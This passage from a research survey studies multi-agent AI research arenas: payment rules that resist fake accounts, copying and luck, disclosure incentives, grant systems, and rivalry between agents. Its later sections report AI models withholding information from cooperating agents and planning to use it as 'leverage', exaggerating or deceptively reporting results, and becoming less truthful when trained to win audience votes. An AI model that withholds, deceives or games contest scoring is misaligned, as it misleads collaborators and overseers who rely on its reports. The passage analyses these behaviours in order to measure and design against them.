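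They tested the method on 13 tasks, rescaling the scores on each so that the worst run counted as 0 and the best as 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter independent runs. It had the highest average on every task except a code-breaking one, where the single long run did better. All three methods had the same budget of language-model tokens, but running the agents' programs didn't count toward it, so one method may have used more machine time than another.

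Flushing and forking both seem to help. On 11 of the tasks, the average was 0.45 for a single run, 0.55 with flushing alone, 0.57 with forking alone and 0.71 with both. The effects varied a lot, though, and on one programming task flushing alone did much better than the combination.

Cai and colleagues also told two of the four branches in each later round to choose a different approach from the current one, even if results got worse at first. One of these two branches won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, so the instruction had no measurable effect on which branch won. The branches may have followed it and tried something different that scored no better. But the result casts some doubt on whether telling agents to be different, as Park and colleagues did in their team instructions, is enough.

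Fork-and-flush might not have solved the Athanor team's problem. The choice of data was built into the agents' checkpoints and written in their files, and flushing does not change the files. The method also drops branches that score lower after a short trial, and Agent 3's alternative model was dropped for the same reason. A new start from the base model would need more time before anyone compared it with the leader.

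### Separating copying from a common origin

The Athanor campaign probably contains both kinds of convergence. The merged models became alike because agents fetched each other's checkpoints, and each transfer is in the record. The early choice of data looks more like the result of using four copies of one model, because the agents made it before they had exchanged any notes or checkpoints. But they could already read each other's files, and the record has only 12-hour totals for those reads, which are too coarse to rule out that one agent saw another's choice in the first hour.

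Studies that mix different models help separate the two causes. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), agents running on Claude and Gemini shared a leaderboard. The difference between their experiments peaked at 0.48, on a scale where 0 means both agents divided their experiments in the same way, then fell to about 0.13 as both settled on the same pretrained component. Identical models cannot explain this convergence. The leaderboard probably caused it, but each agent might also have found the component by itself if it was the best one.

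Both causes appear in one example from *The Interaction Tax* (2026). GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each proposed a solution to an Erdős problem, and their proposals were then combined. GPT-4o gave the same trivial answer in every run, a habit of the model, and the combined result was always that answer, whatever Claude and Gemini had proposed. In another run, the models worked independently, with no combining step, and the group found a solution that Claude did not normally produce. Losing variety sometimes improves the result, though. In another case from the study, an agent gave up an original but badly executed idea for a standard construction and got a better score.

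Discussion can narrow a group's ideas even if nobody copies a solution. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) suggests that closely connected agents treat agreement as a sign of being right and drop unusual ideas too early. Anthropic found a related failure in an experiment where groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

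The remedy for convergence depends on its cause. If agents converge because they copy each other, an arena can slow the spread of solutions, which helped some groups in the network experiments with people. If they converge because they run on the same model, the organisers would need entrants with different models, or at least different instructions, because hiding the leaderboard will not make the agents' first ideas more varied.

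Giving agents different instructions has had mixed results. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ten agents with specialist roles improved a Parameter Golf program from 1.0810 to 1.0731 bits per byte in 200 trials (lower is better). Ten agents with identical instructions reached 1.0745. The researchers credit the difference mainly to more varied proposals and better adherence to limits, but they ran each version only once, so it could be due to chance. Without a record of earlier trials, agents reached only 1.0774. The record may have helped more than the roles did, though sharing one can also make agents converge. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, assigning roles made little difference, and the games were bad with or without them.

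## Theory: what payment rules and disclosure rules reward

The Athanor agents began to share when they learned that the team's best result would count. An arena's organisers cannot turn rivals into a team, but they can choose what to pay for and what participants must publish. Researchers have modelled both choices to find out which payment rules an operator could exploit and when a rival gains by keeping its progress secret.

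### Payment when accounts are free

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, model open autoresearch as a contest for money. A sponsor posts a problem, a scoring program and a budget, then plays no further part. Anyone can submit under any number of accounts, and nobody can tell which accounts share an operator. A submission that beats the best score becomes public at once, and everyone can build on it. No person judges what a submission is worth or whose work it used, so payments can depend only on the measurements and the record.

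These conditions are harsher than in most real contests. Zanolini and Le examined five public challenges, including ECDSA.Fail, and could not establish that any met all three. But several obvious rules fail under these conditions, and an organiser who cannot check identities or referee disputes needs one that works.

Suppose higher scores are better. Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it to 14 in two steps of 5. If a $1,000 prize goes to whoever holds the best score at the end, Alice should win. But a copier can take her public solution, raise its score by 0.01 and collect the whole prize.

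Now suppose the two accounts with the largest total improvement win $600 and $400. Alice has improved the score by 10, in two steps of 5, and Carol has improved it by 4, so Alice gets $600 and Carol gets $400. If Alice submits each step from a different account, both of her accounts beat Carol's. Alice then collects $1,000 and Carol gets nothing.

The table shows how three tricks change Alice's pay under five rules.

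| Payment rule | A copier adds 0.01 | Alice uses two names | Alice cuts one step in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to the final leader | −$1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $600 and $400 to the top two accounts | 0 | +$400 | 0 |
| $600 shared by all accounts that gained at least 3 | 0 | +$100 | 0 |
| $100 per point, plus $50 per accepted step | 0 | 0 | +$50 |
| $100 per point | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule is the simplest case of the one Zanolini and Le recommend. The sponsor fixes a price curve Φ in advance, and a step that raises the score from *a* to *b* earns Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*). At $100 per point, Alice earns $1,000 for her ten points whether she submits under one name or two. The copier earns $1 for the hundredth of a point it added, and this doesn't reduce Alice's payment.

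Cutting a step at some score *c* in between gains nothing, because

[Φ(*c*) − Φ(*a*)] + [Φ(*b*) − Φ(*c*)] = Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)

The same line, read from right to left, shows that joining two steps gains nothing either. The converse also holds. Suppose a payment *r*(*a*, *b*) depends only on where a step starts and ends, and neither cutting nor joining steps ever raises the total payment. Then *r*(*a*, *b*) = *r*(*a*, *c*) + *r*(*c*, *b*) for every *c* in between. If Φ(*x*) is the payment for going from the starting score to *x*, it follows that *r*(*a*, *b*) = Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*). By contrast, a sponsor who pays the square of each gain pays 100 for one step of 10 but only 10 for ten steps of 1, so participants would save up their progress.

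The total bill is Φ at the final score minus Φ at the starting score. A sponsor can therefore limit spending by choosing a curve for Φ that levels off, or by paying nothing for gains beyond a target score. Robin Hanson designed payments of this form for forecasters, and Jacob Abernethy and Rafael Frongillo proposed them for machine-learning contests in 2011.

The proofs assume that everyone else's steps are fixed, so they do not show when an operator would choose to submit. If Alice has privately reached a score of 9 while the public score is 4, submitting secures $500, but her rivals can then start from 9. If she waits, she may reach 14 alone, or a rival may claim the same five points first.

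### Two contests replayed

To see how much these tricks could matter, Zanolini and Le applied different payment rules to the records of real contests. The Quantum Safe Bitcoin challenge (QSB), which closed on 7 October 2026, offered $20,000 for speeding up a computation meant to protect Bitcoin against quantum computers. The top three solvers of the first week were to receive $1,000, $600 and $400, and the top three of the next two weeks $6,000, $3,600 and $2,400. Everyone who had improved the best score by at least 3 per cent would share the remaining $6,000.

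The replay covers one of the contest's two tracks, with 44 accepted steps by 27 solvers. Three of them worked for the sponsors and could not win money. The winner of the track's second period could have taken both first and second prize by splitting existing work between two accounts, earning $9,600 instead of $6,000. The largest gain from fake identities, $4,167, comes from both using three accounts and collecting extra shares of the $6,000 pool.

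| Rule for the same $20,000 | Share of the three best-paid solvers | Largest gain from fake identities | Largest gain for two solvers who pool their steps | Largest gain from cutting a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSB's published schedule | 67% | $4,167 | $3,286 | 0 |
| One price per unit of progress | 48% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner takes all | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed bonus per accepted step | 39% | 0 | 0 | $488 |

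This table leaves out copying, which is the only reason winner-take-all looks safe in it. A newcomer who copied the final solution and added the smallest improvement seen in the contest would have taken the whole $20,000. A single price per unit of progress would have paid the same newcomer $2.48. QSB's own schedule would have paid nothing, though it is vulnerable to fake identities.

Nobody accuses the solvers of any of this. The replay treats QSB's noisy scores as exact. It also cannot show what people would have done under other rules, because different prizes might have attracted different entrants or changed how long they worked.

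Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Zanolini and Le found no prize money for it. Between May 2024 and August 2026, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to about 40 seconds in 91 steps. If a sponsor had paid a fixed price for each second saved, 85 per cent of the money would have gone to the first ten steps, compared with 43 per cent if the sponsor had paid in proportion to the reduction in the logarithm of the time.

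The gap is so wide because halving a 40-minute run saves 1,200 seconds, while halving a two-minute run saves only 60. If the sponsor pays per second saved, the first improvement earns 20 times as much as the second, but under a logarithmic price they earn the same. Nobody could have gained from fake identities under either price curve. The sponsor still has to decide whether a late improvement deserves as much as an early one, and that decision changes payments far more than most of the tricks do.

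### When luck earns money

A proof either passes a checker or fails, but repeated runs of the same training program give slightly different scores. Zanolini and Le tested how easily luck could earn a payment. They renamed one variable in a training program, which cannot change what the program computes, and compared 20 runs of the renamed version with runs of the original. The renamed version scored better 8 times. At $100 for each thousandth of a bit per byte of improvement, a sponsor who relied on one run of each version would have paid $8,480 without getting any real improvement.

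The average loss is easy to calculate. If the measured difference between two equally good programs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and the sponsor pays λ per unit of measured gain, a useless submission earns on average

λ × *s* / √(2π)

A useless program earns nothing half the time and a random amount the other half. A higher bar for acceptance makes these payments rarer but cannot eliminate them. With normally distributed noise, a useless program can produce any set of scores that a good program can, so a rule that pays for those scores and never takes money back must sometimes pay the useless program too.

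Zanolini and Le therefore propose charging for each attempt, much as a lottery charges for tickets. The verifier first decides whether to accept a submission and then measures its gain again on fresh runs. These matter because the runs that led to acceptance are likely to have been lucky ones. Every submission pays a fee into the prize pot, and the fee is at least the average amount that a useless submission would win:

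fee = *p* × λ × *s* / √(2π)

Here *p* is the chance that a useless submission passes the first check, and *s* now refers to the fresh runs. In the main simulation, *p* is 0.159, λ is $31.47 per thousandth of a bit, and *s* is about 31 thousandths, so the fee is about $62.

In the simulated contest, 20 honest accounts made 40 submissions for a budget of $20,000, and a cheat submitted 100 copies of the current best program. The cheat took $16,707 on average when the sponsor based payments on the same runs it had used to decide acceptance. It took $6,172 when the sponsor based payments on fresh runs but charged no fee. When the sponsor added the fee, the cheat lost about $5, which is indistinguishable from breaking even. This last result mainly confirms the algebra, since the researchers set the fee equal to the cheat's expected winnings.

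The fee works only if verifiers are honest and the sponsor knows in advance how noisy a submission can be. The second condition is hard to meet, because participants write the code and can make it noisier. When the cheat's copies were twice as noisy as the sponsor had planned for, the cheat made $10,036 despite the fee. A sponsor could plan for the noisiest program in the researchers' tests, but the fee would be about $422. An honest participant with two submissions would then pay about $843 in fees out of an average of $1,005 in prize money.

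The rule also does not cap what the sponsor owes. With exact scores, the payments add up to the value of the total improvement, but they need not when each gain is measured separately with noise. The simulated pot ended below zero in about 35 per cent of contests at the main noise level and 42 per cent at a lower one, where the fees were smaller. This happened about as often without the cheat. The sponsor could scale down all payments to fit the pot, but then somebody else's later success could reduce what an earlier contributor earned.

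A submission fee also doesn't deter participants from searching for lucky results on their own machines before they submit, as they did with rerolls in ECDSA.Fail.

### Paying for earlier help

Paying participants for raising the score doesn't reward them for how their improvements help later participants. Suppose a change to a program adds 1 point by itself. Three later changes by other people add 4 points each, but would have added only 1 each without the first change. At $100 a point, the first author earns $100 and each later author earns $400, even though 3 of those 4 points depend on the first change.

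One remedy is to pay the people whose work participants say they used, as Boudreau and Lakhani's open contest did. But where accounts are free, a winner can credit a second account of its own and collect that payment too.

Zanolini and Le show that no payment formula avoids this problem. If Dana's submission credits an earlier step to an account called Carol, for example, the rule might pay Carol $50. Carol may be a stranger whose work Dana used, or a second account that Dana owns and falsely credits. The record looks the same either way, so the rule must pay the same. If the sponsor provides the $50, Dana can gain $50 by falsely crediting the second account. If the $50 comes out of Dana's own prize, false credit gains Dana nothing, but Dana can keep $50 by not mentioning a stranger who did help. A rule that encourages neither lie can therefore pay no more for credit than a liar loses by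 lying, which is zero unless somebody can catch and punish the lie.

Their alternative is a royalty that relies on measurement instead of claims. Verifiers score four versions of the program: with both changes, with only the earlier one, with only the later one, and with neither. If the scores are 5, 1, 1 and 0, the two changes together give

5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3

points more than they would separately. The later author pays the earlier one half the value of those points, or $150. In the example with three later changes, the earlier author would end up with $550 and each later author with $250.

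The later author has to pay the royalty, because if the sponsor paid it, operators could earn more by splitting up their own work. An operator could rewrite a change worth 6 points as two halves that add 1 point each alone but 6 together. The two halves have an interaction of 4 points, so the sponsor would owe an extra $200 for the same change. When the later author pays, the money only moves between the operator's own accounts.

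Among royalties of this kind, only the one that shares exactly half of every interaction stops people from profiting by dividing their changes differently and choosing when to submit each piece. But it shares losses as well as gains, so if a later change works badly with an earlier one, the earlier author has to pay part of the loss. Contributors can therefore no longer be sure of keeping what they have earned.

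Copying can also defeat the measurement. Suppose the original change adds 4 points, and a rival submits a new change worth 2 together with a renamed copy of the original. Removing the original now makes no difference, because the copy still adds the same 4 points. The score is 6 with both submissions, 4 with only the original, 6 with only the rival's, and 0 with neither. The measured interaction is therefore −4, and the original author owes the copier the value of 2 points.

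Calculating the royalty also requires that programs still run after verifiers remove a change. Zanolini and Le tested this on better.codes, a public contest to prove mathematical bounds in the proof language Lean. They took 24 pairs of consecutive proofs by different people and deleted from each later proof whatever the earlier author had introduced. Without that material, 22 of the later proofs failed and two ran past the one-hour limit, so the royalty could not have been calculated for any of the pairs. These results don't show that the later authors needed the help. In one pair, the deleted material was only a short name for an existing object and a three-line lemma, which anyone could have written again.

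When changes can be switched on and off, measuring how they interact takes many runs because the results are noisy. The researchers estimate that detecting an interaction worth 1 per cent of a training score takes about 132 runs. They predicted that one pair of training changes would show a clear positive interaction, but after 40 runs the result was still compatible with no interaction. How to pay for earlier help in an arena with free accounts therefore remains an unsolved problem.

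### When to disclose partial progress

An older group of models addresses Alice's decision to publish at 9 or wait for 14. In *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016) consider a project made up of smaller tasks, some of which depend on others. Each task carries a fixed reward for the first participant to publish its solution. A participant who solves a task can publish at once, or keep the solution secret and start on the next task while the others still lack it. Solution times follow an exponential distribution, so time already spent on a task does not reduce the expected time remaining.

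Suppose two equally able participants must solve two tasks in order, and the second task takes twice as long on average. The rewards are *P* for the first task and *Q* for the second. If both participants publish at once, each can expect half of the total, (*P* + *Q*)/2.

Now suppose one of them keeps the first solution secret. This participant solves the first task before the rival half the time. It is then working on the slower second task while the rival works on the faster first one, so it has a one-in-three chance of finishing and claiming both rewards. Otherwise the rival publishes the first solution, and the two compete equally for *Q*. They also compete equally for *Q* if the rival solved the first task before the secretive participant did. The expected earnings from secrecy are

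(1/6) × (*P* + *Q*) + (1/3) × (*Q*/2) + (1/2) × (*Q*/2) = (2*P* + 7*Q*)/12

Secrecy therefore pays only if *Q* is more than four times *P*. If the rewards are $100 and $500, publishing earns $300 on average and secrecy about $308. With rewards of $200 and $400, publishing still earns $300, but secrecy earns only $267. The sponsor spends $600 in both cases.

Banerjee and colleagues extend this to any number of participants and tasks. When some participants are faster than others by the same factor on every task, publishing at once is an equilibrium if rewards are proportional to difficulty, meaning that nobody gains by keeping secrets while everyone else publishes. When the tasks must be done in sequence, rough proportionality is enough. The reward per unit of difficulty can be lower for an earlier task than for a later one, as long as the ratio of the two is at least the best participant's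 share of the group's total ability. With two equal participants, that share is one half, which gives the factor of four above. With ten equal participants, it is one tenth, so the second reward in the two-task example could be 20 times the first. Secrecy is riskier against many rivals because one of them will probably catch up soon.

If only the last task carries a reward, every participant keeps its solutions secret and has to complete the whole project alone. For a long enough line of equally hard tasks, this slows the project by a factor proportional to the number of participants. Park and colleagues used the same contrast between isolated agents and teams to explain their results. However, when tasks branch in Banerjee and colleagues' model, participants who publish everything all end up working on the same task at any moment. The model includes no loss from this, but in a real arena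 it could mean that nobody explores the alternatives.

Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, applies nearly the same model to human researchers. "Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the norm that scientists should share their findings. The philosopher Michael Strevens had argued that scientists need a kind of social contract to share findings before a discovery is complete, because each would do better by keeping quiet while the others shared. Heesen replies that a large discovery usually contains smaller publishable ones, and that scientists earn credit for those too. In his model, two or more scientists work through a series of stages in a fixed order. The first to publish a stage gets all the credit for it. A scientist who has kept earlier stages secret can claim them when publishing a later one, if nobody else has already claimed them.

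Banerjee and colleagues showed that immediate publication is one possible equilibrium. In *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, Heesen (2017) proves that it is the only one when credit is proportional to difficulty, and that anyone who departs from it does strictly worse. This strengthens the case that sharing could arise without enforcement. But a history Heesen cites shows that sharing can hurt those who share. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser and then lost the race to build one, apparently in part because their paper spurred on other teams.

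The disagreement between Heesen and Strevens depends on whether partial results earn enough credit, which an arena's rules determine. EinsteinArena's leaderboard gives credit for a solution that raises the score, but none for an explanation, a useful lemma or a warning about a dead end. Paying for each rise in the score would leave the same contributions unrewarded. It would also give entrants a reason to keep results secret if later gains earned far more than equally difficult earlier ones. QSB may have created this problem by accident. It offered $1,000 for first place in the first week and $6,000 in the next period, and it reset the baseline between the two so that early entrants could not put the later prizes out of reach. Someone with a good idea at the end of the first week therefore had a reason to save it for the next period.

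Organisers can also decide whether to tell competitors about a success. *Contests for Experimentation* (Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu, 2017) studies a contest where nobody knows whether the innovation is possible and contestants choose how much effort to spend. If the organiser announces any success immediately, contestants who hear nothing know that everyone has failed so far, and they may give up. Hiding successes until the deadline avoids this, but contestants may then fear that somebody has already won. Splitting the prize equally among everyone who succeeds reduces that fear. Under some conditions, a hidden contest with a shared prize produces more innovation than a public one where the first contestant to succeed takes the whole prize. Making only one of the two changes does not help. An arena with a live leaderboard cannot use this design, because it reveals each success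 along with the solution.

### Which results need agents that respond to payment

Some of these results are arithmetic and hold whatever the participants want. Two halves of a step earn as much as the whole step, even if the agent that split it wasn't thinking about money. Luck can also drain a prize pot without anyone trying to cheat, because an agent that follows Karpathy's loop will submit lucky changes in good faith. If such an agent ignores the fee and keeps submitting, its fees still cover its winnings on average, provided the noise is no greater than planned.

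The disclosure models of Banerjee and colleagues, Heesen, and Halac and her co-authors require more of participants, who must compare what they would earn from each choice and expect their rivals to do the same. An agent told to get the best score might publish at once because it was instructed to, or hold back because it wants to finish the job first, whatever the reward. The money goes to its operator, who writes the instructions and may decide when to submit. These models are therefore a better guide to operators than to agents. They also leave out what participants give up to enter, except for effort in Halac, Kartik and Liu's model, so they cannot explain why fewer people took part in Boudreau and Lakhani's open contest.

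### Grants of computing time

A prize rewards results after the work is done. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) instead proposes that agents compete for computing time before they start, as human scientists compete for grants. A person called the mayor issues a call for proposals with a topic, a budget and a time limit. Each agent acting as a principal investigator either proposes a project or explains in writing why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One considers whether the method could support the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and the third whether the project is bold enough. The best proposals receive computing time, and each successful investigator directs a group of around a hundred agents.

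This arrangement avoids some of the problems in Zanolini and Le's model because it doesn't meet the model's conditions. The judges act as referees, and the designers create the investigators and give each a lasting identity, so outsiders cannot enter under fake names. The grant comes first, so an investigator loses no computing time by reporting that an idea failed. Agents called skeptics apply for grants to check other agents' results. Investigators present their work at periodic conferences, and the gaps between conferences are meant to let different approaches develop before everyone sees which one is ahead.

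Asaria and colleagues have run the system with about 10,000 agents in all, a few hundred of them principal investigators. The agents filed around 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants. Their task was to improve the early training of language models, and many worked on growing a large model from a smaller trained one. One lab reported that this method reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing, even after counting the computing used to train the small model. Other labs in the system tested the claim and did not all agree, and nobody outside has reviewed the papers. The researchers have not yet compared the system with unorganised agents, or with agents under a central planner, on an equal budget, so the result is not evidence that grants helped.

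Their first rounds also exposed weaknesses. Writing a proposal takes an agent almost no effort, and one small call drew nearly 100. The judge that scored boldness gave scores about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges, either because bold proposals were rare or because the judge was too harsh. In one project, an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computing system, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results. The wrong lab got the credit, even though both labs belonged to the same operator.

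Grants rely less than prizes on agents wanting a reward. An agent that is indifferent to reward still needs computing time to run a large experiment, so the judges' decisions determine which projects go ahead. What the investigators propose may still depend on what they expect the judges to like, and Asaria and colleagues have not measured how much.

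## When agents are rivals: withholding, deception and false reports

In *A Society of Researchers*, an agent cited another lab's experiment as its own by mistake. Between rivals, the same citation could have looked like theft. An arena's public record rarely shows whether an agent misled a competitor on purpose, by accident or because its training had favoured bold claims. Experiments can help distinguish these causes because researchers can control what each agent knows and what it stands to gain.

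### Telling four behaviours apart

Suppose agent A changes a training program, runs it five times and sees an improvement only once. Agent B, a competitor, asks whether the change works.

| Behaviour | What A does | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Does not reply, or replies too late to be useful | A received the question, had the results and could have sent them |
| Honest error | Misreads its log because of a bug, reports five improvements, and B copies the change | A's notes agree with its report, but a corrected count does not |
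| Exaggeration | Reports the one good run as if it were typical | The full log is weaker than the claim |
| Deliberate deception | Concludes that the change is useless and recommends it anyway | A's own notes contradict its message, and A tells the truth when B is a teammate |

A complete log is usually enough to identify an exaggerated claim, but whether the claim was deceptive also depends on what the sender believed. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning is the obvious evidence of the sender's beliefs, but it may not be what determined the message.

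A better test would change only what A is told about B, the agent asking for its results. Researchers could give A the same results many times, telling it in half the runs that B is a teammate and in the rest that B is a rival. A bug would produce about as many false reports in both halves. If A made more false reports to rivals, the rivalry must have caused the extra ones. The same comparison would work for withholding.

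### Withholding when help is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model played a 20-round game. The researchers divided 100 pieces of information among them and gave each agent two tasks at a time, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent.

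Agents in the game earned $10,000 for each task they finished. They earned nothing for sending information, but the researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. The researchers set the ceiling at 204 tasks, the average completed by a simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted its tasks immediately.

Most of the eight models fell far short of the ceiling. To find out whether they were unwilling or unable to do better, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece of information and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the agents made the requests and software answered truthfully. The researchers also tried paying agents $1,000 for each piece they truthfully shared. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage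 of the ceiling. The last column is calculated from the published changes.

| Model | Ordinary game | Software asks, agents answer | Agents ask, software answers | Ordinary game with a sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 61.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 67.3 |
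| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 33.4 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 7.0 |

Three OpenAI models, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, did very well when software answered for them and badly when they had to answer themselves. The researchers conclude that these models withheld information. The private notes o3 wrote before each move support this. About 39 per cent of them contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. The count may include some harmless uses of words such as "leverage", but these are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

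The case against o3-mini is much weaker. In the ordinary game it answered 94.6 per cent of requests truthfully, and its group reached half the ceiling. When software took over making the requests, the group reached only 17 per cent of the ceiling. Unwillingness to help does not explain why the same model did so much worse after this change. The software requested every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have received more requests than they could handle. The version where software answers the requests cannot rule this out, because its agents receive none.

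The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to about 100. Yadav and colleagues describe it as small, at 10 per cent of a task's value, but each task needs four pieces, so the bonuses could total $4,000 on a $10,000 task. GPT-5-mini gained more from instructions than from the bonus. Its output doubled when the researchers told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once, which suggests that GPT-5-mini may have partly misunderstood what the group's goal required.

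In another version, the researchers hid the board that showed each agent's revenue, along with public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes. Output rose by 49 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 22 per cent for o3, but fell by 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Any of the three changes could have caused the effect. If hiding the board did, then ranking agents on a leaderboard might by itself make some of them less helpful, because it also lets them compare themselves with others.

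The game also let agents lie by sending a false value, and only an agent that used that value in a task received a penalty. The response rate counts only truthful replies, so it does not distinguish lies from refusals.

The withholding is more surprising here than it would be in an arena, because these agents shared a goal and had no rank to lose. The study does not show how much rivals would withhold. Each group contained copies of a single model, so the study also does not show how a helpful agent would respond to an unhelpful one. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general capability and its group's output, but eight models are too few to rule out a real link in either direction.

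### A research community built to produce training data

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a simulation in which agents can gain both by helping each other and by outdoing each other. Ten agents work as researchers in a shared world that keeps changing while they think. Each has a private workspace, a discipline and a personality. The AI model Kimi K3 plays all ten, as well as the game master who applies the rules, the referee who judges papers, and a simulated public of journalists, students and sceptics.

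A public board lists about 1,500 open problems in areas such as numerical analysis and materials science. Taking a problem does not reserve it. To claim one, a researcher submits a paper, an answer and the code that produced the answer. An automated conference checks the answer, and the referee then decides whether the paper derives it fully. The first accepted paper closes the problem, and anyone who submits later has been *scooped*. A researcher that takes time to write a careful paper risks being scooped, but the referee rejects papers with incomplete derivations even if the answer is right.

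A second board has about 870 tasks that involve finding a better method. Each task comes with a starting program, a score and a target, and the best result earns a leaderboard point. Researchers also start with 100 coins, which they can use to pay each other for solving a problem, writing a paper, promoting work or granting co-authorship. A market lists offers and requests, and holds the payment in escrow when the item being sold is a file. The game ends when one researcher reaches a target for paper credit, leaderboard credit, coins or public attention.

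A single author earns a credit of *w* for a paper, while two or more authors share 2.2*w*. If they split it equally, two authors get 1.1*w* each and three about 0.73*w* each. A third author is therefore worth adding only if it makes the team at least one and a half times as likely to publish first.

The rule rewards shared authorship whether or not the authors worked together. A researcher that has finished a paper alone can raise its credit from *w* to 1.1*w* by adding the name of another researcher that did nothing. If two researchers each finish a paper and put both names on both papers, each earns 2.2*w* instead of *w*. The conference checks the answer and the derivation, which don't show who did the work. The number of joint papers would therefore be a poor measure of cooperation.

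The race to a target also weakens the incentive to share. A researcher that publishes alone moves ahead of every rival by *w*. With a co-author, it earns a little more but gains no lead over the co-author, who might be its closest competitor. A deal is more attractive if the two have different targets. For example, a researcher that wants coins can sell a place on its paper to one that wants credit.

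*K2-Horizon* describes these rules in detail, but its account of the lab gives no figures for how often researchers traded, were scooped or deceived each other. By 20 August 2026, the K2 Team had records of 380 runs, 238 of them played to the end. The runs yielded about 3,000 researcher trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did, and nearly 32,000 decisions by members of the simulated public. The team used this data to train its own models, because agents that work on isolated tasks never have to cooperate or compete.

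Researchers could use the same records to study rivals, by counting the requests that an agent ignored or by comparing its messages with the files in its workspace to find false claims. But the results would describe Kimi K3 playing assigned characters, so an agent might withhold a result because it was given a secretive personality. Kimi K3 also judges the papers, so it may overlook mistakes it tends to make itself.

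In a second version of the lab, the agents don't compete but share the single goal of reaching the target on every method-improvement task. They divide the work according to what each does best, share unfinished results and draw on a joint allowance of submissions. Comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of rivalry, because the work and the way agents organise it also differ. A cleaner comparison would keep the problems and instructions the same and change only whether agents win separately or together.

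The lab's trajectories are meant for training, so a model may learn any deception that worked in them, along with useful habits such as dividing work. *K2-Horizon* describes a filter that removes details such as account names and rejects records where the model identifies itself as another model. It lists no step to check the lab's records for agents that misled a rival.

### What an audience rewards

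Training that favours whatever wins can make agents less truthful, even if they have no plan to mislead. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were told to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose one message. In one training method, the model learned from the message the majority chose and the reasoning that had led to it. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts on each message. The trained models then competed with their untrained versions for the simulated audience's votes, and GPT-4o checked each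 message for harmful content.

The table shows the main results for text feedback. A model no more persuasive than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of the votes.

| Task and harm | Model | Votes won by the trained version | Harmful messages before training | Harmful messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
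| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The researchers also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, for both models. Across the five kinds of harm, the only decrease was in Llama's disinformation on social media.

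Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40 per cent, but this is about four more pitches in a test set of 1,024 products. The strongest result is Qwen's disinformation on social media, with about 32 more false posts if the model wrote one for each of the 1,024 articles. The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training methods or models. It sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that produced that gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's harms.

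El and Zou compared each trained model only with the original, so their experiment cannot separate the audience's influence from the effects of extra training. They could have also trained a model on messages picked at random and checked whether it became less accurate too. They averaged three runs of the check for harmful content, which reduces errors in the checking but does not show whether repeating the training would give the same result.

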